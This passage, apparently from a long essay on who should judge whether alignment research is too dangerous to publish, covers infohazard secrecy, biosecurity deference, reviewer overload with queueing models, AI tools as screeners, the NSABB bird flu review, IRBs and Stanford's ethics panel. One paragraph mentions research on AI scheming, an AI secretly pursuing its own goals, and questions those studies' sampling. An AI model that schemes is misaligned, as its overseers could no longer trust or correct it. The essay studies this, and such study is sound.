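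Another participant argued that if progress takes many contributors, that is a reason for secrecy, because a few people are less able than the whole world to turn an idea into dangerous technology. He added that what matters is the gap between safety and capabilities, so secrecy could be worthwhile even if it slowed alignment research. Millidge thinks secrecy would widen the gap, because capabilities researchers are more numerous, share their work freely and can test their ideas more easily. Neither offered a measurement of how much secrecy slows each field.

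The most effective objection was to the post's title. The commenter who wanted to ask whether others would publish anyway pointed out that Millidge's essay opens by acknowledging that true infohazards exist. Millidge objects that people keep too many things secret, which doesn't show that the concept is flawed. The post's author mostly agreed and changed the title, though he still thought that the concept, as people on LessWrong use it, encourages the great man theory.

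*Infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept* (2021) argues that information rarely harms people who share the same goals, so frequent talk of infohazards is evidence that people's interests conflict. This is right about companies that compete to build powerful AI, since an alignment researcher has good reason to fear what they would do with her result. It is less convincing as a criticism of secrecy among colleagues, because someone who shares the group's goals can still reveal a secret by accident.

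### Deference in biosecurity

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes what can happen when a few cautious people control a whole field's discussion. Its author works on preventing catastrophic pandemics within the effective altruism movement. The post is her own account, supported by quotations from colleagues and mentors, most of whom she doesn't name.

According to the post, Open Philanthropy controlled access to all of the movement's community-building work in biosecurity. Its staff were more cautious about infohazards than other experts, and they had too little time for newcomers to learn their reasoning in individual conversations, let alone criticise it. Senior people disagreed about what was safe to discuss, and explaining why a fact was dangerous might spread it. Junior members therefore deferred to conclusions without knowing the reasons behind them.

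One biosecurity researcher said that newcomers fixated on a "gospel" of approved projects, and that people kept asking him whether he would work on protective equipment or on ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air. He sensed that even some experienced people were reluctant to look beyond these options, although many other projects would help defenders more than attackers.

The post uses protective equipment to show how secrecy weakens policy advice. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, not counting storage. They last about five years, so a permanent stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. A government would want to know which pathogens could justify this and why ordinary masks wouldn't be enough, but advocates feel unable to discuss those details. A mentor of the author said that advocates who couldn't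 fully explain their advice were making other people suspicious and causing a backlash. A sympathetic professor reportedly could not understand how the group expected to solve a problem without discussing what it was.

The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, another funder, welcomed the post but thought that infohazards explained only part of the opacity. Writing things up takes time, and funders worry about publicity and relations with donors. He thought these obstacles were easier to remove than disagreement over dangerous information. If he is right, some of the silence that juniors attributed to caution about pandemics had these more ordinary causes, and they had no way to tell which was which.

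Alignment researchers still discuss most things openly, and the post presents their online debates as a model for biosecurity. They could lose this openness if senior people decided in private which ideas others may discuss.

### Why like-minded reviewers make the same mistakes

The two fields share a major funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Transformer describes a field where funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings, and many are close friends or partners. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and professional work on alignment isn't enough.

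Senior people who decide together have often read the same arguments and learned to judge from the same mentors. People who agree with them are also more likely to win their trust and later replace them. If the group shares a mistake, each member takes the others' agreement as confirmation. Transformer cites a paper that warns of this problem in research on scheming, which is when an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The paper notes that most of the studies claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected powerful AI soon. It compares them to the scientists who overestimated apes' grasp of language fifty years earlier. Reviewers who joined the field because they fear AI may likewise read danger into a draft.

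Adding reviewers from the same background does little to correct a shared mistake. If reviewers share half the variance in their errors, as in the earlier voting example, the average of five estimates is only as accurate as the average of 1.67 independent ones, and even a thousand such reviewers would be no more accurate than two independent ones. A sixth reviewer from the same background raises the figure from 1.67 to 1.71, while an outsider who judges no better but makes unrelated mistakes raises it to 2.25.

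The outsider is also one more person who could leak the idea. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, which is Conjecture's middle assumption, adding a sixth reviewer lowers the chance that the idea stays secret from 77% to 74%. For most findings, much better judgment is worth this small added risk, but it may not be when a leak would be catastrophic.

### Dissent, written reasons and appeal

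Even a group that includes a dissenter gains little from her if she hears everyone else's opinion first. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down their verdicts before they discuss the draft. Asking a member to argue the other side is a weaker remedy, because that member has the same information and habits of thought as the rest of the group. The group also needs to record the dissenter's objection when it overrules her, so that members can later see who was right.

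If outsiders such as junior researchers could read why the circle blocked a paper, they could learn its standards, point out mistakes, and check whether it treats similar cases alike. Conjecture gave five examples of presumptive infohazards but no general test for a borderline idea. One reader complained that Conjecture had published a process and left the real policy to the judgment of project leaders and the coordinator.

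Explaining why a method is dangerous may reveal the method. Under Conjecture's rules, staff should share information about secret projects by word of mouth and keep it out of writing when possible. A circle could still give a partial reason without describing the idea, such as that it seems new and works in large models. It could also keep the full reasons sealed until someone else publishes the idea. If a reviewer had predicted that a method would cut training costs by 20% and that nobody else would find it for three years, the circle could then check both predictions. Reviewers would regain some of the feedback that Millidge says they lose through secrecy, but only on ideas that eventually become public.

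An appeal has to go to someone outside the group that made the decision, or the same people will probably repeat their mistake. Conjecture's rules allowed no appeal from the coordinator's ruling on who could learn a secret. An independent author can ask for another opinion, since nobody can stop her from publishing. Only authors whose work the group has blocked have a reason to appeal. Nobody appeals on behalf of the people a mistaken release could harm, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, the idea is public. A right of appeal therefore corrects only excessive caution, unless the group also waits a few weeks before each release and lets a dissenting member ask for a second review.

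## What happens when reviewers have too much to read?

Written verdicts and second reviews take time, and senior alignment researchers have little to spare. Millidge, who argues against secrecy, expects requests for review to overwhelm any trusted group. A commenter on Conjecture's policy, who works for Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, feared that a single coordinator would have the same problem. The commenter warned that a coordinator who controls a project without being in constant contact with it will slow it down, and gave the example of a project that takes two extra months because the coordinator is too busy to say whom the team can talk to.

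Both are predictions. No organisation has published how many requests its reviewers get or how long authors wait for an answer.

There is some direct evidence that willing reviewers are scarce. In September 2022 a LessWrong post, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, proposed a central hub where any researcher could submit work that wasn't obviously safe to publish, and a few trusted people would read it and offer guidance. Its author hoped the load would be manageable because the field was tiny. About a dozen people in the field told the author that the idea might be useful, but there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of reading and coordinating. The author concluded that someone would have to pay highly trusted, well-informed people to do this instead of research, which seemed questionable to the author. The sample was small, and the field has grown since.

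### How long an idea waits

Suppose ideas reach one reviewer at random times, λ of them in an average week, and she can finish μ a week, though some take her much longer than others. If she reads them in order of arrival, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait before she starts on a new one:

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ)) weeks.

The term μ − λ is her spare capacity. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit. The table shows the results for a reviewer who can handle two ideas a week.

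| Ideas arriving per week | Average wait before she starts | Ideas still without a verdict after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 weeks | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 weeks | 14% |
| 1.8 | 4.5 weeks | 45% |
| 1.9 | 9.5 weeks | 67% |
| 2 or more | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

When 1.8 ideas arrive each week, the average author waits more than a month, even though the reviewer has a tenth of her time free. One hard case or a few drafts in the same week create a backlog, which takes her many weeks to clear because she has so little spare time. The rates are invented, and the formula is only a guide. Waits would be half as long if every idea took her exactly the same time, and longer if authors all sent their drafts just before a conference deadline.

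Adding reviewers helps only if they divide the work. If all four members of a group must read every idea, each of them faces all 1.8 ideas a week, so four people clear no more than one does, and the author waits for the slowest of them. If each idea goes to whichever member is free, hardly any idea waits at all. But then one person's judgment decides, and the group loses the benefit of a vote. With the independent errors used earlier to compare voting rules, the choice for a group of four looks like this:

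| Rule | Most ideas the group can clear per week | Harmful finding (value −1) gets out | Useful finding (value +1) gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member reads each idea | 8 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Two read it, and another only if they disagree | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Three read it and the majority decides | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| All four read it and at least three must approve | 2 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Having two reviewers read each idea, and a third only when they disagree, gives the same verdicts as a majority of three with about a quarter less reading. It also limits most ideas to two readers, which lowers the risk of a leak. For a group that now requires everyone to read everything, the only drawback of switching to this rule would be a few more harmful releases.

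### What journals and conferences have measured

Journal and conference reviewers judge quality rather than danger, but their workload is much better documented. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, report that submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, rising 42% in the last year. Assuming two hours per review, they estimate that reviewing the 2026 papers took about 184,000 hours, three-quarters of which went to papers that the conference rejected.

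The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, according to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), a Chinese news report. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a few authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which delayed good papers by days to weeks. The queue formula predicts this kind of delay, which affects people who did not cause it. In October arXiv limited everyone to two new papers a month.

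AI-written text accounts for some of the growth in submissions. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) describes a study by the editors of *Organization Science*, who ran an AI-text detector on 6,957 submissions over five years. Submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 while the quality of the writing fell, and deputy editors rejected many of them at the first screening. The evidence that AI caused the growth is weaker for machine learning. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cautions that submission counts at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, do not show that automation caused the growth there. ICLR says much of it came before AI tools were good enough to matter.

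A conference that receives more papers can avoid giving each reviewer more to read by recruiting more reviewers, although many of the recruits will be graduate students. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or about four each. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to AAAI, another AI conference, roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000, while the reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people.

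A trusted circle can't grow the same way without making leaks more likely. If each member has a 95% chance of keeping the circle's secrets, as assumed earlier, growing from five members to fifteen would cut the chance that everyone keeps them from 77% to 46%.

### Approving, refusing, skimming and giving up

An overloaded reviewer can *approve by default* whatever doesn't look alarming, which releases harmful findings. This is tempting for someone who advises friends informally, because a quick yes pleases the author and nobody is likely to trace any harm back to the conversation.

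Journals tend to *refuse by default* instead. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) reproduces a letter from a journal that rejected Turner's paper unread because it had more submissions than it could review. ICLR will reject papers at random when an author exceeds its new quotas. Refusing by default suppresses useful findings, and in danger review it may also lead an author to think an expert found her idea dangerous when nobody has looked at it.

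Reviewers who skim release more harmful findings and withhold more useful ones. In the model, a reviewer whose errors are twice as large as a careful reader's releases a harmful finding with probability 0.31 instead of 0.16, and a useful one with probability 0.69 instead of 0.84. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites two signs that conference reviewers skim. More than 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained references that don't exist, and 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were very likely AI-generated. In the paper's survey of software engineering researchers, one reviewer planned to refuse requests in 2026 unless the topic was fascinating. If danger reviewers chose their reading the same way, dull-looking findings, such as a trick that saves 20% of training costs, would wait longest for review.

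Some authors also stop asking for review. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a team that withdrew its paper from ICLR after four rejections and accused the reviewers of not reading it and letting AI write the reviews. The accusation may be wrong, but the team had lost confidence in the reviewers either way. If an author in that position has a dangerous idea, one who is eager for credit will publish it and a cautious one will drop it. The person who proposed the review hub had already abandoned a few lines of research because they touched on capabilities that were not widely known, and told a beginner that this was one way to handle the problem. Those projects won't be counted among the findings that reviewers suppressed.

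### Triage and deadlines

Triage, a quick first sorting, works well in a crowded queue because the last few requests cause most of the delay. If authors can on their own use written criteria to settle a tenth of the 1.8 ideas that arrive each week, the average wait drops from 4.5 weeks to 2.1. If they settle half, it drops to about three days.

Triage could start from Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking by risk. A paper that adds another example to a known finding would be published without review, and a new insight into how networks work would go to a reviewer. The checklist's wording matters, because one limited to whether a result makes training cheaper would have cleared the induction-heads study, which made no such claim. Authors also fill in the checklist themselves, and one who thinks of her idea as a minor trick will mark it harmless. A reviewer can check for this by reading a random sample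 of the cleared drafts, perhaps one in ten.

Arbuzov and his colleagues simulated a more elaborate version for conferences, in which reviewers rank short summaries and read only the highest-ranked papers in full. In the simulation, this took a little over half the expert hours and chose better papers. But they had no measurements of how well people judge papers from summaries, and assumed that one such judgment is as accurate as one full review. That assumption is riskier when judging danger than when judging quality, since the harmful part of a finding may be a detail that its author didn't think worth summarising. They also found that ICLR's limit on new authors would save only about 4% of the reviewing hours, while 76% of the papers it blocked had a lead author who had just entered the field. A trusted circle that rationed requests would similarly hurt newcomers most, and they have the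 fewest other people to ask.

A deadline can limit the wait. The Lightcone commenter suggested separate time limits for the coordinator at Conjecture:

- Whether a member may mention a private project to a particular person: the same day, ideally within three hours.
- Whether a new collaborator may join a secret project: two days.
- Whether a project may become less secret: an opinion within five working days, and then either a refusal or a plan to make the change within two weeks of the request.
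- Votes by outside judges: about a month, agreed in advance.

These limits put quick questions ahead of slow ones, which shortens the average wait even if the reviewer works no faster. They don't settle what happens when the reviewer misses the limit.

If silence counts as consent, the rule does little harm while reviewers keep up. If one idea arrives each week, only 2% would be published after four weeks without a verdict. At 1.8 a week, 45% would, assuming the reviewer works through the list in order. The safeguard is weakest when there is most to check, and an author who wants approval can send her draft in the busiest month. If silence counts as refusal, the same 45% would stay private, including the useful ideas, and a reviewer could block a rival's paper by ignoring it. Conjecture required approval from a strong majority of its outside judges, so a judge who never replied would in effect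 have voted no, unless the company counted only the replies.

If reviewers miss a deadline, I would allow publication by default only for ideas that triage rated low-risk, because publication is irreversible and a delay usually isn't. Other drafts should go to a substitute reviewer whom the group has already named. An independent author isn't bound by these rules and can publish whenever she likes, so for her a deadline is mainly a promise that makes it reasonable to wait.

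### Paid reviewers

Paying reviewers doesn't increase the number of trusted people, but it can buy more of their time. If pay let the reviewer in the example clear four ideas a week instead of two, the average wait at 1.8 arrivals a week would fall from 4.5 weeks to about a day and a half. The extra hours would come out of her own research, which is the objection the review hub's proposer raised.

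A new journal for alignment research plans to try paying reviewers to judge the quality of papers. In *an alignment journal coming soon* (2026), its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, say reviewers' attention is the scarce resource. They set an ambitious goal of about a month from submission to publication and promise to publish turnaround times and reviewer load. If they do, alignment research will have its first public figures on how long review takes. The journal won't judge whether an idea is dangerous in the long term, though. Its editors plan an ethics review only for "demonstrable, immediate harms" and doubt that a journal can assess a paper's long-term effect on the world with much certainty.

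Who pays reviewers could also bias their judgement. When a reader asked whether the journal would take money from AI labs, one of the organisers answered that the risk of real or apparent bias was probably too great. A reviewer paid by a lab to judge danger would have the same conflicts of interest as a lab employee. Paying by the hour would avoid the incentive to skim that a fee per verdict would create. *Position* (2026) proposes rewarding conference reviewers with credits instead of money, but credits are worth little to a senior researcher who seldom needs favours from the system.

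### AI models as first screeners

Conferences have begun to use AI models to help with reviewing because the models read quickly and never have a backlog. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, covering over 20,000 reviews, in which an AI agent commented on human reviews. Of the reviewers who received its comments, 27% revised their reviews. At AAAI's 2026 conference, participants rated AI reviews favourably on technical points but considered them "complementary rather than interchangeable" with human ones. Editors at *Organization Science*, however, found reviews written with AI harder to read and less concerned with data. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) also describes problems with such tools.

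None of these tests measured whether a model can recognise a dangerous finding. A model can search the literature to check whether an idea is new, but it has no better access to the labs' secrets than any other outsider.

Even a fairly good screening model would let some harmful ideas through. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and one careful person reads what it flags. If 2% of ideas are harmful, she reads about 12 of every 100. A harmful idea then has a 0.24 probability of getting out, compared with 0.16 if she read everything carefully and 0.31 if she skimmed everything. So the model is worth using only when she would otherwise be too exhausted to read carefully. If many groups relied on the same model, they would tend to miss the same harmful ideas, so asking a second group would add less protection than it seems to.

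A more basic problem is secrecy. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) warns that giving an AI tool a manuscript under review can breach confidentiality, because the tool may learn from it. In alignment research, the company that runs the tool may be among those the author least wants to tell. If the researcher with the 20% saving pastes her draft into a frontier lab's model, she may disclose the idea to the lab, depending on what the lab's terms allow it to store and read. A model running on her own computer would avoid this, but would probably be a weaker judge.

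Busy human reviewers may disclose a researcher's idea by showing her draft to an AI model. In 2026, ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, sent out watermarked papers and found that reviewers had used AI tools in about 1% of its reviews, despite explicitly accepting a ban on them. It rejected 497 papers as a result. Watermarks probably miss some offenders, so the true share may be higher. An author who asks a busy colleague for a confidential opinion should therefore ask him not to show the draft to an AI model.

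## How do other fields choose the judges of dangerous research?

Bodies in other fields have judged danger, and most have left written rules on who decides, recorded votes and public complaints, which alignment research lacks. A US government board advised on whether two bird flu papers were safe to publish. Ethics boards decide whether universities and hospitals may run experiments on people. A panel at Stanford University reviews AI projects before they receive grants. In 1979 a federal court stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

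| Body | Who picks the judges | Rule on conflicts of interest | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) | The US health secretary | Members with a conflict withdraw from the case | Advises the government |
| Institutional review board | The institution that runs it | No member helps review a study in which they have a conflicting interest | Can stop a study at that institution |
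| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | The organisers, from the university's faculty | No legal rule, and panelists review colleagues' projects | Holds up the grant |
| Federal district court | The president, with the Senate's consent | Judges must withdraw if they have a stake | Can forbid publication |

### Two bird flu papers

Epstein (2025) recalls in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Health officials feared it might evolve to do so. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, paid for experiments to find out whether it could. In Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier mutated the wild virus and let it evolve in ferrets until they caught it from one another through the air. Yoshihiro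 Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, put a mutated H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus, and the resulting virus also spread between ferrets. In 2011 they submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

The White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and alerted the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, which asked the NSABB for advice. According to HHS's *Charter, National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012), the health secretary appointed up to 25 voting members, none of them full-time federal employees, for overlapping terms of up to four years. They held security clearances, and their fields could range from virology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. NIH, which had funded the experiments, supplied the board's staff, and an NIH employee approved every agenda and could adjourn a meeting.

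The board could only make recommendations. Before this case it had reviewed few manuscripts. In 2005 it reviewed two on rebuilding the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic, and recommended publishing both in full. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair in 2012, later wished it had spent longer on them.

Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, originally published in *Nature*, describes the first review. On 12 October 2011 eight members received the papers, with instructions to destroy them afterwards. The rest of the board soon joined in, and over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety,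 biosecurity, and bioethics*, and the board had never before recommended a restriction. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, was very uncomfortable with redaction at first but changed his mind because the experiments looked too easy to repeat.

HHS passed the advice to the authors and journals in December as "non-binding recommendations", as CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported. The editors were willing to consider it only if the government found a way to give the full details to the flu researchers who needed them.

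Nobody found a workable system for selective release. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board in March 2012 that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Redaction could also have damaged an international agreement, made the year before, under which countries shared flu samples. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that no agency was willing to take on the job.

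### The reversal and the vote

In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a closed meeting, mostly of academic flu researchers, that recommended publishing both papers in full. At the meeting, the authors explained that the mutant viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. They then revised their papers, and NIH asked the board to review them again.

On 29 March the voting members met at NIH, with about 60 officials and administrators observing. They read the revised papers for two hours, then heard from the authors and security officials. The next day they voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

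NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority judged that Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority judged that his virus seemed as dangerous as the wild strain it came from, and that the paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations could improve monitoring of wild viruses, but the minority warned that natural strains might evolve differently and that watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones.

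These eighteen people had read the same manuscript and questioned the same author, and they still split on a largely factual matter. Most of them also had fewer options than in November, because redaction was no longer possible and they could recommend only full publication or none. A member who liked redaction best, publication second and suppression least would have switched his vote without changing his mind about the danger. Keim and several colleagues still preferred controlled access, and Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy. So fewer members came to think the paper safe than voted to publish it.

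The outcome also depended on the threshold. Twelve of 18 votes is exactly two-thirds, but a three-quarters rule would have required 14 and blocked the paper. Under Conjecture's undefined "strong majority", staff could have argued about whether 12 of 18 was enough.

HHS accepted the advice in April, and both papers were in print by that summer.

In November 2012 the board tried to turn its experience into criteria. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) concedes that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments" and gives four signs that a paper might need restricted publication:

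1. It creates a strain that spreads more easily, is more harmful or poses a comparable risk of substantial harm.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Misuse would take little further information and only readily available skill and equipment.

The board did not decide whether a paper had to show all four, and thought one could sometimes outweigh the rest. An alignment researcher could borrow the list, but people who expect powerful AI within five years would answer the second question differently from people who expect it in fifty. She would also need a substitute for the first, because there is no agreed AI finding equivalent to a more infectious virus.

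### The complaints about the second meeting

About ten days after the vote, Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who had opposed publishing Fouchier's H5N1 paper, wrote to NIH that the meeting's agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the leaked letter and discloses that Osterholm ran the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.

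He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and would be affected by the board's decision. He said that nobody who monitored H5N1 on the front line had tested the claim that publication would help with monitoring, and that the classified security briefing was close to useless. He also revealed that Fouchier had told the meeting about another mutation, not in the paper, that let the virus spread between ferrets without repeated passage from animal to animal. He expected the board to face the same argument over the next manuscript. He thought officials had been looking for a way out of the government's predicament, and did not allege a sinister motive.

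Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, answered it point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and had found no comments from Osterholm. She also said he had suggested no other experts, although he said he had tried to get some invited. According to Patterson, one official each from the US Department of Agriculture and the World Health Organization had represented the people who monitor the virus, many members had called the security briefing thorough, and the board's members were themselves impartial experts.

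Outsiders can't settle most of this, because the meeting was closed. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said that Osterholm's points were valid and deserved further discussion. Both complainants had been outvoted, but the structural problem they described is visible in the charter. NIH staff decided who spoke and for how long, so NIH could influence the outcome without rigging anything.

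Some members also depended on NIH to fund their own laboratories. When asked whether members might have feared angering their funder, Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, said he would be lying if he claimed the thought had not crossed his mind, but that he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, a non-voting board member who headed the NIH institute that had funded the flu research, called the idea of revenge "preposterous".

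The formal rules would not have covered this worry. Under NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*, advisers may not take part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. That clearly applies to a member with shares in a company whose product is under review, but it fits a scientist who wonders about her next grant much less well. In 2014, after the board had been idle for about two years, the government dropped 11 of its original members, including Keim, Casadevall, Imperiale and Osterholm. Whatever the reason, the episode shows that the people who appoint a board can also replace it.

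Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, proposed a presidential commission in its place. It would have its own staff and budget, call its own meetings and set its own agenda. Agencies would nominate members, but an agency could take only a limited part in discussing research it had funded. Journal editors, who in her view had become the judges by default, could ask the commission for advice. She left open whether its verdicts would be binding and how the government would enforce them.

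She also said that because members had sworn to keep the discussions confidential, they could not correct the inaccurate leaks and uninformed commentary that appeared.

### From advice to a funding ban

The controversy showed that the United States had no general policy on making pathogens more dangerous. The rules that followed mostly moved the decision from the finished paper to the grant application, before what one board member called "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

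Epstein finds the same structure in every policy since 2013. A written trigger determines which proposals need extra review, a list of principles determines which can pass, and people above the funding agency check the result. This higher review is meant to reduce the agency's conflict of interest. Under the 2013 rules for H5N1, the higher reviewers could block a grant but couldn't require the agency to fund one.

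In May 2024 the government replaced its scattered rules with one policy, which covered only government-funded research and required that the benefits justify the risk of a pandemic. Epstein criticises it for dropping the principle he considers most important, that scientists should not build a pathogen that nature would be very unlikely to produce. Such a pathogen could cause a pandemic only if it escaped from the research meant to guard against it.

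An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to replace the 2024 policy with a stricter one, and NIH began to suspend or end projects. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, the government stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026.

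The new federal policy on gain-of-function research changes both who judges the research and what they judge. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the old rules worked mainly from lists of pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent if the work might produce one of several dangerous outcomes, such as easier spread, and could significantly harm society. The government will not fund research that meets this definition. Work that only might meet it can still be funded, but the university must review it first, and then an independent body that serves the whole government must clear it. Huxiu's article adds that this body takes over a job that funders used to do themselves.

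Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls under the ban, and those who do so falsely can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Agencies had 90 days to set up the independent body and 120 to explain the details (Becker's Hospital Review, *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026 (Infection Control Today, *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy*, 2026), so nobody can yet say how the new judges will rule.

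The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also describes supporters of regulation who feared that vague wording would cause confusion.

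Biologists could at least begin with a list. Under the 2012 rules, a proposal went to review if it involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and one of seven named kinds of experimental result. Epstein notes that the rules would have covered both flu experiments. No such list exists for AI, and Kosoy thought that publishing one might be dangerous. The 2026 biology policy has no list, so it covers dangers that nobody thought to name, but scientists find it harder to tell in advance what it forbids.

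Even this policy applies only to people who want federal money. It acknowledges that stopping the research nationwide would take a new law (quoted in Jones Day, 2026). Companies pay for most of the research that makes frontier AI models stronger, and an independent researcher who posts on a forum may have no grant to lose. Reviewing proposals would also have missed the 20% saving, since the researcher found it by accident.

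### Ethics boards and the consistency of their verdicts

Institutional review boards (IRBs) have more power than the NSABB and review far more cases. The Common Rule, the regulation that most US agencies apply to the human-subjects research they fund, requires each board to have at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions about a study but may not otherwise take part in reviewing it.

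These minimum standards are low. On a board of five, one person can count as both the non-scientist and the outsider, so the other four can all be scientists employed by the institution. A majority of members, including a non-scientist, must be present, and a majority of those present decides, so two votes can approve a study.

The institution's officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot allow one that it has refused. When the board refuses a study, it has to give the researcher its reasons in writing and let her reply.

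Because many boards often have to review one study, researchers have been able to compare their verdicts, which nobody has done for reviewers of alignment research. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) followed an observational study of care at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The boards received the same plan and handled it as follows:

| What the clinic's board did | Clinics |
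|---|---|
| Exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify | 1 |
| Gave it a quick review | 10 |
| Required a full review | 31 |
| Refused it as too risky | 1 |

The median approval took 286 days, with a range of 52 to 798, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals alone. Only one of the 43 boards refused. The boards disagreed much more about how closely to review the research and what to change than about whether to approve it. Low-risk studies are also easier to judge. When Goldman and Katz (1982) sent deliberately flawed proposals to boards at American universities, the 22 that took part applied ethical and scientific standards very inconsistently.

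A test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, shows how much one lax board can matter. Its investigators made up a surgical gel and a company, then asked three private review boards to approve a trial on patients. Two refused, but the third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously. After the investigators disclosed the test in 2009, Coast stopped taking new studies and soon closed. A real company would have needed only that one approval, just as an author needs only one journal to publish a paper.

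IRBs are a poor model for judging AI research, first because they usually have no jurisdiction over it. Experiments on language models rarely have human participants, and a researcher without an employer has no board. Even when a board does have jurisdiction, under the Common Rule it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a cheaper training method hastened dangerous AI, that would be such an effect. IRBs protect the people in a study, whose risks the board can describe in advance and who can refuse to take part. Nobody can ask for consent from everyone a more powerful AI system might affect.

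### Stanford's panel for AI grants

Researchers at Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review to cover the harms to society that IRBs leave out. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), who ran it, describe its first year with a large AI grant programme at the university. Applicants who passed the ordinary review for scientific merit wrote a short statement on how their project could harm society or groups within it and what they would do about this. Panelists from different departments read the statements and asked researchers to reconsider any they found unsatisfactory. The university released the money only after the researchers had completed the process.

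The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones, or 39% in total. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, people being left out of a project's planning, dual use (research that could be used for harm as well as good) and unrepresentative data.

Researchers seemed to like the review. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced their design. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 77%. The respondents also depended on the same programme for money, and the people reporting the results had designed the review. Nobody measured whether any project did less harm as a result, which would be very hard to do.

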